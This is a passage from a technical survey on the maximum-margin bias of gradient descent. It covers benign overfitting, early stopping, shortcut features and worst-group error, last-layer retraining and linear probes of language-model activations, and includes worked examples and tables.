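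When n = 100, d = 10,000 and ‖μ‖ = 5, the ratio is 2.24, which gives an error rate of about 1.3% for Gaussian noise. The normalized margin is about 11. When μ = 0, the labels are random and the error rate is 50%, but the margin is still about 10. The inputs have a length of about 100 in both cases, so the margin bound is uninformative. The 1.3% error rate is also far from optimal, since a classifier that used the true μ would make about three errors in ten million.

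Cao and colleagues prove lower bounds that match up to constants in two settings. They also show that noise that varies in strength across directions can help. If the noise variance in the kth direction falls like k^(-α), with α between 1/2 and 1, the length of μ needed for a low error rate doesn't grow with d when n is fixed.

Some wrong labels can also be harmless. Muthukumar and colleagues let one feature determine the true labels and flip a fixed fraction of the training labels, less than half. When there are a few high-variance features, including the one that determines the labels, and very many low-variance features to absorb the noise, the shortest least-squares solution fits every flipped label. Its error rate against the true labels still goes to zero as n grows.

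A classifier can have a low error rate even when its squared error is nearly as large as that of always predicting zero, because shrinking the scores makes them inaccurate as numerical predictions without changing the predicted labels. Let s be the fraction of the true coefficient that the solution recovers, and let c be the standard deviation of the contribution from all the other features. The error rate is 1/2 - arctan(s/c)/π, and the squared error is (1 - s)² + c². With s = 0.1 and c = 0.01, the error rate is 3.2% and the squared error is 0.81, compared with 1 for always predicting zero.

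### When stopping early beats the limit

Fitting every label increases errors on new data when there aren't enough spare features to absorb the noise. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies Gaussian inputs whose labels follow a logistic model with true weights w*. Inputs near the true boundary get either label with probability close to one half, so the distribution isn't separable. A training set is still separable if it has at least as many features as examples.

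As training continues, gradient descent's logistic loss on new examples goes to infinity, and the squared error of its predicted probabilities stays above a positive constant. If training stops at the right time, both measures approach their best possible values as the number of training examples grows. This holds for every problem of the kind Wu and colleagues study.

These two failures come from the length of w, so rescaling it could fix much of the problem. A third result concerns the error rate, which rescaling can't change. If w* uses only a few features, and the number of features exceeds n by a factor of order log n, then every classifier that fits all the training labels, including the maximum-margin one, has an error rate above the optimum by at least a constant times 1/√(log n). Halving this lower bound requires n⁴ examples instead of n. Gradient descent with a well-chosen stopping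 time needs only a number of examples polynomial in the desired accuracy. In a simulation with 2,000 features and 1,000 examples, the loss and error rate on new data were close to optimal at a suitable stopping time, and both were worse once the model had fitted every training label.

The lower bound is consistent with the favourable results of Muthukumar and colleagues and Cao and colleagues, which rely on many more features than examples or on well-separated classes. The bound applies to any classifier that separates the training data, whatever its margin, because every such classifier fits the noisy labels. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the maximum-margin classifier can do even worse, with an excess error rate that doesn't shrink as n grows.

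Early stopping works here by keeping w short. An argument like Shamir's shows that gradient descent from zero stays within distance ‖u‖ of a comparison vector u until the training loss falls below that of u. If u is w*, or its most important part, stopping at that point gives a classifier that fits the data about as well as w* does and is not much longer. The stopping time in the theorems depends on the unknown w*, so they describe what ideal tuning could achieve. In practice, the stopping time has to be chosen with a validation set.

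Adding a fixed penalty on the squared length of w has a similar effect to stopping gradient descent early. Wu and colleagues show that after t small steps of size η from zero, w is within 45 degrees of the minimizer of the loss plus ‖w‖²/(2ηt), and between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long. This holds for any smooth convex loss.

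## Which features does a maximum-margin classifier rely on?

The guarantees about new data so far assume that it comes from the same distribution as the training data. In use, a feature's relation to the label can change. For example, a classifier might learn to tell cows from camels using photographs that mostly show cows in meadows and camels in deserts. The animal's shape is a stable feature, because its relation to the label is the same in training and in use. The background is a shortcut feature, which predicts the label in most training photographs but may fail elsewhere. The few training photographs of cows in deserts and camels in meadows are the leftover group, the examples that a classifier using only the shortcut gets wrong.

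The maximum-margin problem is to find the shortest w that gives every signed example a margin of at least 1, so it doesn't distinguish stable features from shortcuts. If a feature has size B, a weight of 1/B on it contributes 1 to the score and adds 1/B² to the squared length of w. A feature ten times as large therefore adds a hundredth as much for the same contribution. As a result, the shortest w can rely on a large shortcut to classify the majority, even though it then needs extra weight to classify each remaining example by some detail peculiar to that example. Researchers call this use of peculiar details memorization, because they don't help with new examples.

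### What the exceptions cost

A small example shows when this solution has the smaller weight norm. In each signed example, the first entry is the shortcut and the second is the stable feature. The majority examples are all (B, 1), and the k leftover examples are (-B, 1). Each leftover example also has its own noise feature, which equals N in that example and zero in all others.

Let m be the amount that the shortcut contributes to a majority example's score. In the maximum-margin solution that score is exactly 1, so the stable feature contributes 1 - m. A leftover example gets -m from the shortcut and 1 - m from the stable feature. It needs another 2m to reach a margin of 1, which takes a weight of 2m/N on its noise feature. The squared length of w is therefore

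m²/B² + (1 - m)² + 4km²/N²,

and it is smallest at

m = 1/(1 + 1/B² + 4k/N²).

A new leftover example has different noise, on which w has no weight, so its score is 1 - 2m. With B = 10 and N² = 1,000, the results are:

| Leftover examples in training | Shortcut's contribution m | Stable feature's contribution | Score of a new leftover example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.08 | -0.83 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.29 | -0.42 |
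| 250 | 0.498 | 0.502 | 0.005 |
| 500 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.34 |

With 20 leftover examples, the classifier fits the whole training set but gets every new leftover example wrong. With 500, it gets new ones right. A classifier that uses the shortcut and memorizes the exceptions has a squared length of 1/B² + 4k/N², while one that uses the stable feature alone has a squared length of 1. The switch comes at 248 leftover examples, where the first length exceeds the second.

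The formula does not include the number of majority examples, because duplicate examples don't change the hard-margin problem. Five hundred leftover examples are enough whether the majority has a thousand examples or a million. The scale of the shortcut relative to the stable feature matters more. If the shortcut is no larger than the stable feature (B = 1), m is only 0.48 with 20 leftover examples, and new leftover examples are barely classified correctly.

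The maximum-margin classifier is less accurate here than one that uses only the stable feature, even without any change in the data. The squared length of the maximum-margin solution is 1 - m, so with 20 leftover examples its normalized margin is about 3.5, compared with 1 for the stable-feature classifier. On new data, the stable-feature classifier makes no errors, while the maximum-margin classifier fails on the whole leftover group.

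In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) proposed this account of memorization to explain why larger models can do worse on minority groups. Extra features correspond to a larger N² in the example, so memorization requires a smaller weight norm. They defined groups by the combination of label and shortcut, weighted the training loss so that every group counted equally, and measured the error on the worst group. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which gender is a shortcut for hair colour, the smallest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. Networks large enough to fit every training image had worst-group errors above 60%, although their average error was lower.

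In a synthetic version with 3,000 examples, 90% of them in the majority, the best worst-group error was 28.5%, from a model too small to fit all the data. The error levelled off at around 55% for much larger models. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the shortcut with pure noise, a large model gave the best result, so the harm came from the shortcut. But the stable features in this simulation were much noisier than the shortcut, so even an ideal classifier for the training distribution would have used both. In the cow and camel problem, the animal's shape is sufficient by itself, and it is less obvious why a classifier would use anything else.

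### Geometric skew

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied that harder case in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*. They began with a data set in which the maximum-margin classifier ignores the shortcut. This data set is the earlier example without noise features, where memorization is impossible. Each point has a stable feature equal to the label and a shortcut feature equal to B or -B. Multiplying the four possible points by their labels leaves two signed examples, (B, 1) and (-B, 1). Any weight on the shortcut lowers the margin of one of them, so the maximum-margin direction is (0, 1), even if the shortcut agrees with the label in 99% of the training set.

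In real data, unlike the four points, examples of the same class vary. Some cows are harder to recognize than others, and a classifier needs a longer weight vector to give all of them a margin of 1. Nagarajan and colleagues found that this length grows with the number of training examples. Fitting a small leftover group therefore takes a shorter weight vector than fitting the whole training set, and they call this difference in length geometric skew.

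Their theorem bounds m, the shortcut's contribution to the score of a majority example, in terms of the skew. Let V be the length of the shortest vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1 without using the shortcut. Let v be the length of the shortest vector that, also without using the shortcut, gives the leftover examples a margin of at least 1 and all other examples a margin of at least 0.

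For the lower bound, consider a classifier whose shortcut contributes 1 to each majority example and -1 to each leftover example. The other features then have to contribute 2 to each leftover example, which takes a vector of length 2v. The squared length of the whole classifier is 4v² + 1/B², and the maximum-margin solution can't be longer than that. But if the shortcut contributes only m < 1, the other features have to contribute at least 1 - m to every example, which takes a length of at least (1 - m)V. Comparing the two lengths gives

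m ≥ 1 - √(4v² + 1/B²)/V.

The upper bound comes from the leftover examples. They need a contribution of 1 + m from the other features, which takes a length of at least (1 + m)v. (Here v need not take the majority examples into account. The two versions of v were nearly equal in the measurements.) Since V is the length of a solution without the shortcut, the best solution is no longer than V, and so

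m ≤ V/v - 1.

If v is tiny compared with V and the shortcut is large, m must be near or above 1, but if v is close to V, m must be near zero. To guarantee that m is positive, the theorem also requires the leftover group to be sufficiently easier to fit than the majority. The bounds are loose, as Nagarajan and colleagues acknowledge. In the example with 20 leftover examples, m is 0.92 and the bounds are 0.70 and 6.1. With 500 leftover examples, m is 0.33, the upper bound is 0.73, and the lower bound is negative.

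The skew also explains how the size of the majority can matter. Suppose that, apart from the shortcut, the n signed examples are perpendicular vectors of length R, so each one has to be fitted separately. Then the squared length of the weight vector is m²/B² plus (1 - m)²/R² for each majority example and (1 + m)²/R² for each leftover example. It is smallest when m is the number of majority examples minus the number of leftover ones, divided by n + R²/B². For a large shortcut, m is about 0.8 if 90% of the examples are in the majority, and it is zero if the groups are equal in size. Fitting many identical majority examples without the shortcut requires no longer a weight vector than fitting one, but each additional varied example increases the length required.

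To test the idea on images, Nagarajan and colleagues trained classifiers to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They passed each image through 50,000 random ReLU features, enough to make the training set linearly separable, and added one shortcut feature with the value 100 or -100, about a tenth of the length of the image's own feature vector in magnitude. The shortcut agreed with the label in between half and all of the training examples, depending on the run, and in none of the test examples. The maximum-margin classifier's test accuracy fell steadily as the shortcut agreed with more of the training labels. The weight vector needed to fit the digits without the shortcut also grew longer as the number of examples increased, as the explanation requires. Both patterns also appeared with two classes of CIFAR-10 images.

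This experiment computes the maximum-margin classifier directly, so slow training can't be the cause. The experiment doesn't explain why the length grows. Nagarajan and colleagues treat the growth as an observed fact and suspect that larger samples contain rarer and harder examples.

They also found a colour shortcut in data where colour carried no information about the label. They tinted photographs of cats and dogs, making 99.9% of the training images bluish and the rest greenish, regardless of the animal. When all the test images were greenish, a residual network lost at least 20 percentage points of accuracy. The tint mattered because it determined which colour channel showed the animal brightly enough to be useful. A bluish image has 95% of its brightness in the blue channel and 5% in the green one, and a greenish image has the reverse. For a linear classifier, the shortest weight vector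 that fits a bluish image has the same 95-to-5 split, so it produces a score only about a tenth as large on the greenish version of that image. The 20 or so greenish training images are few enough to memorize.

### When the shortcut outweighs the stable feature

A classifier can use a shortcut without making mistakes because of it. In the first example, the shortcut contributes a third of the score when there are 500 leftover examples, yet the classifier still classifies new leftover examples correctly. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) raise this objection to Nagarajan and colleagues, who bound the shortcut's weight without comparing it with the stable feature's weight.

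Their own theorem makes that comparison. Each input has d features. The first is the shortcut, B or -B, the second equals the label, and the other d - 2 are independent standard Gaussian noise. The training set has n examples, k of them in the leftover group. For large enough n, the theorem assumes that

- k is below n/10,
- d is at least C₁k log(3n), and
- B is above C₂√(d/k),

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. With probability at least 1 - 1/(3n), the shortcut then contributes more to the maximum-margin classifier's score than the stable feature does. The score of a new leftover example is therefore Gaussian with a negative mean, so the classifier gets fewer than half of these examples right.

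The proof has the same trade-off as the exact example. Puli and colleagues build a classifier that uses the shortcut but no stable feature. Its noise weights are a small multiple of the sum of the leftover examples' signed noise vectors. A leftover example's noise has a squared length of about d, so its dot product with this sum is about d. For a majority example, the dot product is a random number of order √(kd), which is much smaller than d when d is large compared with k. Multiplying the sum by about 2/d therefore adds about 2 to each leftover example's score and hardly changes the others. The classifier's squared length is about 4k/d + 1/B², the formula from the example with d in place of N².

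They then show that every separator that relies at least as much on the stable feature as on the shortcut is longer. The squared length of such a separator can fall below 1, because noise weights can help the majority too. The proof limits how far it can fall by finding a weighted average of 10k signed examples that any such separator must fit, which requires k < n/10. The resulting lower bound is roughly 10k/d when d is much larger than k, compared with 4k/d for the shortcut route.

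A corollary covers models with fewer features than examples. This would be a notable extension, because many explanations of shortcut learning rely on having more features than examples. But the constants in the proof are very large, with C₁ at about 5.6 million. For 1,000 examples with 100 in the leftover group, the theorem would require about 4.5 billion features. Having fewer features than examples would take a training set of more than 100 million examples for a single leftover example. The theorem therefore doesn't establish the result at ordinary sizes, though a similar result may well hold there, since the proof makes no attempt at tight constants.

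### Limit or unfinished training?

Puli and colleagues also trained a linear model on data of this kind, with 1,000 examples, 300 features and B = 10. The shortcut agreed with the label in 90% of the training examples and 10% of the test examples. Gradient-based training on the logistic loss reached 100% training accuracy and a loss of about 10⁻⁹. Test accuracy stayed below 40% and was still worse than chance after 50,000 passes through the data. The model got about 90% of new majority examples right and about 30% of new leftover examples. Puli and colleagues attribute this failure to the preference for a large margin.

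The maximum-margin classifier for these data probably behaves very differently. With about 100 leftover examples and a squared noise length of about 300, the formula from the exact example gives m = 0.43, which is already below one half, so new leftover examples would on average get a positive score. The formula also leaves out the noise in the 900 majority examples. With fewer noise features than examples, weights that fit the leftover group also change the majority's margins, so memorization requires a larger weight norm.

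With slightly fewer features, the argument is exact. Suppose no combination of the shortcut and the noise separates the data, so every such combination gives some example a negative margin. Adding such a combination to the stable feature then leaves at least one example with a margin below the stable feature's weight. For every example to have a margin of at least 1, that weight must exceed 1, which makes the whole vector longer than the one that uses the stable feature alone, with weight 1. The maximum-margin classifier therefore gives the shortcut zero weight.

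Candès and Sur's threshold can be used to predict whether the shortcut and the noise can separate the data. Separating the data this way is equivalent to telling majority from leftover examples by their noise, with the shortcut's weight acting as an intercept. The noise is unrelated to which group an example belongs to, and 90% of the examples are in one group, which gives a predicted threshold of 0.255 features per example. With 200 features in total, there are 0.198 noise features per example. This is below the threshold, so the maximum-margin classifier almost certainly uses only the stable feature. Puli and colleagues report a run of this size that reached 100% test accuracy. The trained model still gave the shortcut some weight, which suggests that it had not converged to the maximum-margin classifier.

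With 300 features the ratio is 0.298, slightly above the threshold, so the shortcut plays some part in the limit. Its size can be estimated with an approximation that becomes exact for large Gaussian data sets. Let c be the combined contribution of the shortcut and the stable feature to an example's score, and let q be the length of the noise weights. Margins of 1 are possible if the average of

max(0, 1 - c - qg)²

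over the examples and over a standard Gaussian g is at most q²(d - 2)/n. The shortest solution under this condition has a contribution of about 0.99 from the stable feature and 0.09 from the shortcut, with q about 0.10. The score of a new leftover example would then have a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.10, so the classifier would get practically all of them right.

The reported accuracies show that the trained model was far from the estimated limit. For a linear model on these data, accuracies of 90% and 30% imply that the shortcut contributed about 0.9 to the model's output, measured in standard deviations of the noise, and the stable feature only about 0.4. In the estimated limit, the shortcut still contributes 0.9, but the stable feature contributes about 10. The model had separated the training set mostly with the shortcut and noise, and had hardly begun to use the stable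 feature. This is consistent with a training loss of 10⁻⁹, because a long weight vector can have a tiny loss even when its direction is poor.

So this run is better evidence about unfinished training than about the maximum-margin classifier. Nagarajan and colleagues call such a delay statistical skew, and research on simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple patterns first, also concerns the order of learning. But the same approximation does support the corollary's qualitative claim. For 1,000 examples with 100 in the leftover group, the shortcut overtakes the stable feature at around 750 features, still fewer than the number of examples. Puli and colleagues' run with 800 features doesn't test this estimate because it used weight decay and the AdamW optimizer, which change the limit.

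Puli and colleagues also trained a two-layer network with 200 hidden units on 3,000 examples with 100 features. After 40,000 passes, its training loss was under 10⁻¹⁰, but its test accuracy was still below 50%. A linear maximum-margin classifier would use only the stable feature on these data, because there are far too few noise features to separate the examples. That calculation doesn't apply to the network, which has many more ways to memorize, so we can't tell from this run whether the network would still fail in the limit of training. Their proposed remedy, a family of losses that discourage very large margins, doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

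### When the largest margin is also the best choice

The maximum-margin classifier can also achieve the lowest possible worst-group error. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) identify such a case in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* by looking at the most extreme examples in each group.

In their model, the stable feature of a signed example has mean μ. The shortcut has mean ψ in the majority and -ψ in the leftover group. Both features have noise with the same distribution in every direction. Let X(p) be the farthest that the noise pushes any of p majority examples towards the boundary, and X(k) the same for k leftover examples. For a unit vector with weight a on the stable feature and b on the shortcut, the smallest margins in the two groups are about

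aμ + bψ - X(p) in the majority, and aμ - bψ - X(k) in the leftover group.

If the noise is bounded, as with a uniform distribution on a disc, both groups come close to the maximum possible displacement once they are large. X(p) and X(k) are then nearly equal, even if the majority group has far more examples. Any weight on the shortcut lowers the smaller of the two margins, so the best choice is b = 0. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin classifier converges to the one that uses only the stable feature if X(p) - X(k) becomes negligible compared with ψ. In this model, that classifier has the best possible worst-group accuracy.

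Gaussian noise has no maximum, and larger samples contain more extreme values. Among 10,000 examples the largest displacement is typically about 3.85 standard deviations, and among 100 it is about 2.51. The majority therefore has the examples closest to the boundary, and a positive b moves them away from it. If the difference X(p) - X(k) is at least 2ψ plus a small correction, Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that the classifier converges to the direction that would be best if there were no leftover group, with a and b in the ratio μ to ψ. Solving for the best b in the two expressions above gives the cases in between:

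b = the smaller of (X(p) - X(k))/(2ψ) and ψ/√(μ² + ψ²).

This is another form of geometric skew, since fitting a group with more extreme examples takes a longer vector. Chaudhuri and colleagues say their result fills a gap left by Nagarajan and colleagues, who gave a lower bound that is informative only when the skew is large enough but did not describe the distributions for which this happens.

The shortcut does fairly little harm in the unfavourable case of this model. With μ = 5, ψ = 1 and Gaussian noise of variance 1, the two sample sizes above give b = 0.196. The error rate on new leftover examples is then about 1.3 in a million, compared with 0.3 in a million for the stable feature alone. In Chaudhuri and colleagues' Gaussian example, the conditions imply that the shortcut contributes less than a seventh of the average majority score. The stable feature has to be strong enough to separate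 the training data almost on its own, so the shortcut can't outweigh it as it does in Puli and colleagues' theorem.

The two results differ mainly because of how easily the classifier can memorize examples. Chaudhuri and colleagues assume that the largest displacement is nearly the same in every direction and hardly varies from sample to sample. That is realistic when the number of examples grows and the number of features stays fixed. The assumption fails with thousands of noise features and a small leftover group, because one can choose a direction after seeing the data in which the noise raises every leftover example's score. This can happen even when the noise is bounded. In the exact example, every number is bounded and the classifier still memorizes 20 leftover examples. The favourable result therefore requires too few spare features to memorize the leftover group, and a majority whose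 hardest examples are no harder than the leftover group's.

Chaudhuri and colleagues looked for both conditions in image data. They fine-tuned a standard residual network on CelebA and on Waterbirds, which contains bird photographs in which the background is a shortcut for the type of bird. They then reduced the network's 2,048 final features to the four combinations that explain about 99% of their variance, and trained a linear classifier on those. Worst-group accuracy barely changed, from 63% to 66% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 40% on CelebA. A linear classifier with only four features has almost no capacity to memorize individual images, so memorization in the last layer can't account for most of the errors.

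Histograms of the strongest combination of features on Waterbirds had long tails in each group instead of the sharp edges of a uniform distribution, which is consistent with the unfavourable case. This evidence is indirect because the network had already learned its features from images with the shortcut. Its earlier layers may have memorized exceptions or mixed the background into every combination before the linear classifier was trained.

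## Do real training runs get close enough to the limit for it to matter?

A trained model can rely on a shortcut for two reasons. The maximum-margin classifier may itself use the shortcut, because combining it with memorization of the examples it misclassifies takes a shorter weight vector than fitting every example with stable features (geometric skew). Or the model may pick up the shortcut early in training, and training may end long before later steps outweigh it, even if the maximum-margin classifier doesn't use the shortcut.

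The two explanations predict different results from longer training. If the limit is the cause, the shortcut's share of the score converges to a fixed positive value, and neither more steps nor faster convergence removes it. If early learning is the cause, the share keeps falling, though only about as fast as 1/log t, and a method that approaches the limit sooner would reduce it faster. Duplicating training examples also distinguishes the two explanations, because it changes the first steps but never the maximum-margin classifier.

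### What the first steps leave behind

Nagarajan and colleagues demonstrate the early effect, statistical skew, on their four-point data, where the maximum-margin classifier ignores the shortcut. If the shortcut has size 1, a fraction p of the signed examples are (1, 1) and the rest are (-1, 1). The first gradient step follows their average, (2p - 1, 1), so it gives the shortcut a positive weight whenever p is above one half. From then on, gradient flow from zero on the averaged exponential loss has an exact solution:

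shortcut weight = ½ log[(1 + 2pt)/(1 + 2(1 - p)t)],

stable weight = ½ log[(1 + 2pt)(1 + 2(1 - p)t)].

The shortcut weight never falls. It rises towards ½ log(p/(1 - p)) and stays there while the stable weight slowly outgrows it. The ratio of the two weights depends heavily on p:

| Share of majority examples | Ratio at t = 100 | At t = 1,000 | At t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
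| 90% | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 99% | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.19 |

Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version for data without geometric skew. The ratio of the shortcut's contribution to that of the other features is at most of order log(p/(1 - p))/log t and at least of order log[(1 + p)/(1 + √(p(1 - p)))]/log t. Both bounds are zero when p is one half and increase with p. The earlier 1/log t rates hold for all separable data, so they don't show how the delay depends on the strength of the correlation.

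In the four-point example, the delay alone causes no errors on inputs like those in training, because the margin of a leftover example, log(1 + 2(1 - p)t), is always positive. A leftover example can get the wrong label if its shortcut is larger in use than in training. With p = 0.99, this happens when the shortcut is more than 2.3 times its training size at t = 1,000, or more than 5.3 times at t = 1,000,000.

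Nagarajan and colleagues tested neural networks for statistical skew using pairs of training sets that differ only in how often examples occur. The control set contains every image twice, once with a shortcut that matches the label and once with one that does not. The skewed set repeats the matching images until they outnumber the others ten to one. The shortcut was an extra image channel, entirely on or off, in a handwritten-digit task and a coloured line in a CIFAR-10 task. In both tasks, the network trained on the skewed set lost more accuracy than the control network when the shortcut's size and its relation to the label changed.

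This design would completely isolate the early effect for a linear classifier, but not necessarily for a network. Although the copies also leave the network's margin problem unchanged, that problem can have many stationary points, and the copies may influence which one training approaches. The extra reliance on the shortcut could then be permanent.

### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

Other explanations also start from the order of learning, but they emphasize how simple a feature is rather than how often it agrees with the label. Shah and coauthors studied this simplicity bias in 2020 and, according to Puli and colleagues, proved that a neural network learns a linear function before a nonlinear one, within the first pass through the data. Puli and colleagues object that an early preference doesn't explain why the network fails to learn a more predictive feature later. It also can't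 explain a choice between two linear features, as in their own experiment.

Gradient starvation, which Pezeshki and coauthors proposed in 2021, may explain the later failure. Once a model classifies an example confidently with one feature, the example's gradient is tiny, so it contributes little to learning any other feature. In the four-point data, every signed example has a stable feature of 1, so under gradient flow on the exponential loss the stable weight grows at a rate equal to the loss. Anything else that lowers the loss slows that growth. With 99% of the examples in the majority, the stable weight eventually takes about five times as long to reach a given level as it would without the shortcut.

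The factor of five is modest because the leftover examples can be fitted only with the stable feature. The delay becomes far longer if the model can also memorize them. In Puli and colleagues' data with Gaussian noise, the stable feature is again 1 in every signed example, so for the logistic loss its weight never grows faster than the average loss. By the time the training loss reached the reported value of about 10⁻⁹, the shortcut and the noise had removed almost all of the gradient for the stable feature, and gradient flow would need at least a billion units of time to add 1 to its weight.

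Puli and colleagues nevertheless reject gradient starvation as the explanation for their experiment. The theory of Pezeshki and coauthors assumes that the feature representations of any two examples have the same small dot product. A linear model on Puli and colleagues' data violates this assumption, yet the penalty on large scores that Pezeshki and coauthors derived from their theory still works there. The published theorem therefore doesn't cover this case, but the gradient may still have been too small to learn the stable feature, as the calculation above suggests.

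### A shortcut that hides a nonlinear signal

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (June 2026), LaBonte and Muthukumar follow the competition between a simple and a complex feature through most of training. Their inputs have d entries, each 1 or -1. The label is 1 if the first two entries differ and -1 if they match, which is the exclusive or (XOR) rule. Neither entry alone gives any information about the label, and no linear classifier labels all four combinations of the two correctly. The third entry is a shortcut that agrees with the label except in a fraction λ of examples. The other entries are random.

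The model is a two-layer ReLU network, and stochastic gradient descent trains both layers on the logistic loss. Every minibatch contains new examples, so memorizing exceptions doesn't help lower the loss and can't explain why the network might still rely on the shortcut.

Training goes through three phases:

- In a very short first phase, each neuron's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as that neuron's output weight.
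- The shortcut weights then grow exponentially. The XOR weights can also grow in proportion to their size, but the extra push they get at each step is smaller by a factor of about √d.
- Once the shortcut dominates, majority examples have a positive margin of about γ and leftover examples a negative margin of about the same size. The majority's gradients then shrink like exp(-γ), and the growth of the XOR weights slows accordingly.

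LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that after a number of steps proportional to (log d)/η, where d is the input length, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and to zero on the leftover group as d grows. Without the shortcut, the same kind of network would learn XOR in about that many steps. The proof requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d, so the leftover group's share of the data must shrink to zero as d grows.

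When λ is constant, the leftover errors eventually stop the growth of the shortcut. In a simplified model of one neuron, the shortcut settles where γ = log((1 - λ)/λ), and the XOR weight then grows exponentially at the rate

2λ(1 - λ) log((1 - λ)/λ).

If the XOR weight starts at 0.001, it overtakes the shortcut after about 18 units of time when the leftover share is 10%, 84 units when the share is 1%, and 571 units when the share is 0.1%. With a step size of 0.05, that is about 370, 1,700 and 11,400 steps.

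LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations of the full network broadly agree with the simplified model. With enough leftover examples, some neurons learn XOR after about 500 steps and accuracy on the leftover group rises, while other neurons keep the shortcut. As in the four-point data, later training outweighs what the network learned first without erasing it. The simulations and the simplified model are preliminary evidence, because there is still no full proof for constant λ.

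### A direct test on retrained last layers

Retraining only a network's last layer allows a direct test, because the theorem for linear classifiers applies there unchanged. Earlier research found that retraining the last layer on held-out data could improve worst-group accuracy, apparently even if the held-out data had the same group imbalance as the training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested whether the bias towards a large margin explains this improvement.

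They hypothesised that the features of each class might shrink towards the class average during ordinary training, an effect known as neural collapse. The majority dominates these averages, so the original last layer would favour the majority. The features of held-out examples would not have collapsed, and retraining the last layer on them would lead to a maximum-margin classifier that ignores the shortcut. Unlike Puli and colleagues, they saw the maximum-margin classifier as the remedy, in line with the favourable case that Chaudhuri and colleagues identified.

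Hill and colleagues used a ResNet-50 on two image data sets, Waterbirds and CelebA, and the language model BERT-Base on two text data sets, CivilComments and MultiNLI. In CivilComments, the model must label online comments as toxic or not, and the shortcut is mentions of demographic identities. In MultiNLI, the model must identify the logical relation between two sentences, and the shortcut is negation words.

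Neither part of the hypothesis held up. The features had not collapsed even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. To test the second part, Hill and colleagues measured the distance between the direction of the retrained last layer and that of a support vector machine trained on the same features. The last layer had still not converged to the support vector machine after ten times the usual number of steps.

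Training for ten times as many steps is a weaker test than it sounds, because Hill and colleagues used a step size of 0.001 for it, compared with 0.01 in their other retraining runs. Ten times as many steps at a tenth of the size cover about as much training time as one ordinary run. The result therefore shows that an ordinary run ends well short of the limit, but it gives little evidence of how much would change in a much longer run.

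Some of these data sets may also have no hard-margin limit. The held-out part of CivilComments has about 22,600 comments, and the last layer of BERT-Base has only 768 features. If no linear classifier labels all the comments correctly, the last layer's weights may converge to a finite vector, as Ji and Telgarsky showed for data that are not separable.

Hill and colleagues then compared each group's test accuracy with its smallest margin on the held-out data. They also varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, in both the training set and the held-out set, while keeping the amount of data fixed. The second comparison gave much stronger correlations on most data sets:

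| Data set | Smallest margin and test accuracy, by group | Worst-group accuracy of retrained and ordinary networks, by group ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.27 to 0.29 | 0.90 to 0.96 |
| CelebA | 0.46 to 0.53 | 0.35 to 0.93 |
| CivilComments | -0.14 to 0.06 | 0.995 to 0.999 |
| MultiNLI | 0.21 to 0.50 | 0.74 to 0.87 |

The margin correlations are moderate on CelebA, at about 0.5, weak on Waterbirds and absent on CivilComments. The measure also matches the theory poorly. Hill and colleagues define it as the smallest score among correctly classified examples, which leaves out every error. As written, it also doesn't divide by the length of the weights, so a longer weight vector can raise it without moving the boundary.

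The evidence for group balance is better. Retraining clearly improved on ordinary training only when the held-out set was more balanced than the training set. With the benchmarks' standard group ratios and no class balancing, retraining either lowered worst-group accuracy or left it within one standard deviation of the original. Some of the earlier success on Waterbirds came from this difference in balance. Images of waterbirds on land make up about 1% of the training set (56 of 4,795) but 11% of the validation set, which the earlier work used for retraining.

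These results rule out the proposed explanation of last-layer retraining, but they don't show whether the limit or early learning causes shortcut reliance, because a better-balanced set affects both. It contains more distinct leftover examples, which increase the weight norm the maximum-margin classifier needs for memorization and make the first training steps favor the shortcut less.

### Linear probes

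Researchers who study language models' internals often train linear probes. A probe is a linear classifier, usually a logistic regression, that predicts a property of a text, such as whether a statement is true, from the model's internal activations. Researchers often also want the probe's weight vector to be the direction along which the model represents the property. In that case, it matters which separator training selects and how close it gets to the maximum-margin limit.

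Marks and Tegmark describe a problem with this use of logistic regression in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). If activations vary along one direction with the truth of a statement and along another with some unrelated feature, logistic regression can find a direction that differs from the truth direction. This can happen even when the other feature varies independently of truth in the data, and so is not a confounder.

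A small example shows how a large margin produces this failure. Let the truth direction be (1, 0) and the unrelated feature's direction be (0.5, 0.866), 60 degrees away. Each activation is the truth direction times 1 or -1, plus the unrelated direction times 1 or -1, with all four combinations equally common. Multiplying each activation by its true/false label (1 or -1) gives either (1.5, 0.866) or (0.5, -0.866). The maximum-margin direction is perpendicular to the unrelated direction, which puts it 30 degrees away from the truth direction. In any other direction, the unrelated feature would reduce the margin of some examples.

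Marks and Tegmark's alternative, the mass-mean probe, is the difference between the average activations of true and false statements. In the example, the unrelated feature cancels in both averages, so the difference points exactly along (1, 0). They report that such probes are about as accurate as probes trained with other techniques, including on data unlike the training set. The directions are also "more causally implicated in model outputs", meaning changing activations along them has more effect on the output.

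If the classes are equally large, the first step of gradient descent from zero points along the mass-mean direction, because the sum of the signed examples is proportional to the difference between the class averages. Later steps turn the probe towards the maximum-margin direction. In the example, the two signed examples are perpendicular, so gradient flow on the summed exponential loss gives them margins of exactly log(1 + 3t) and log(1 + t). The probe is 11 degrees from the truth direction at time 1, 20 degrees at time 10 and 26 degrees at time 1,000. Like stopping early, a strong penalty on the length of the weights keeps the probe near its starting direction.

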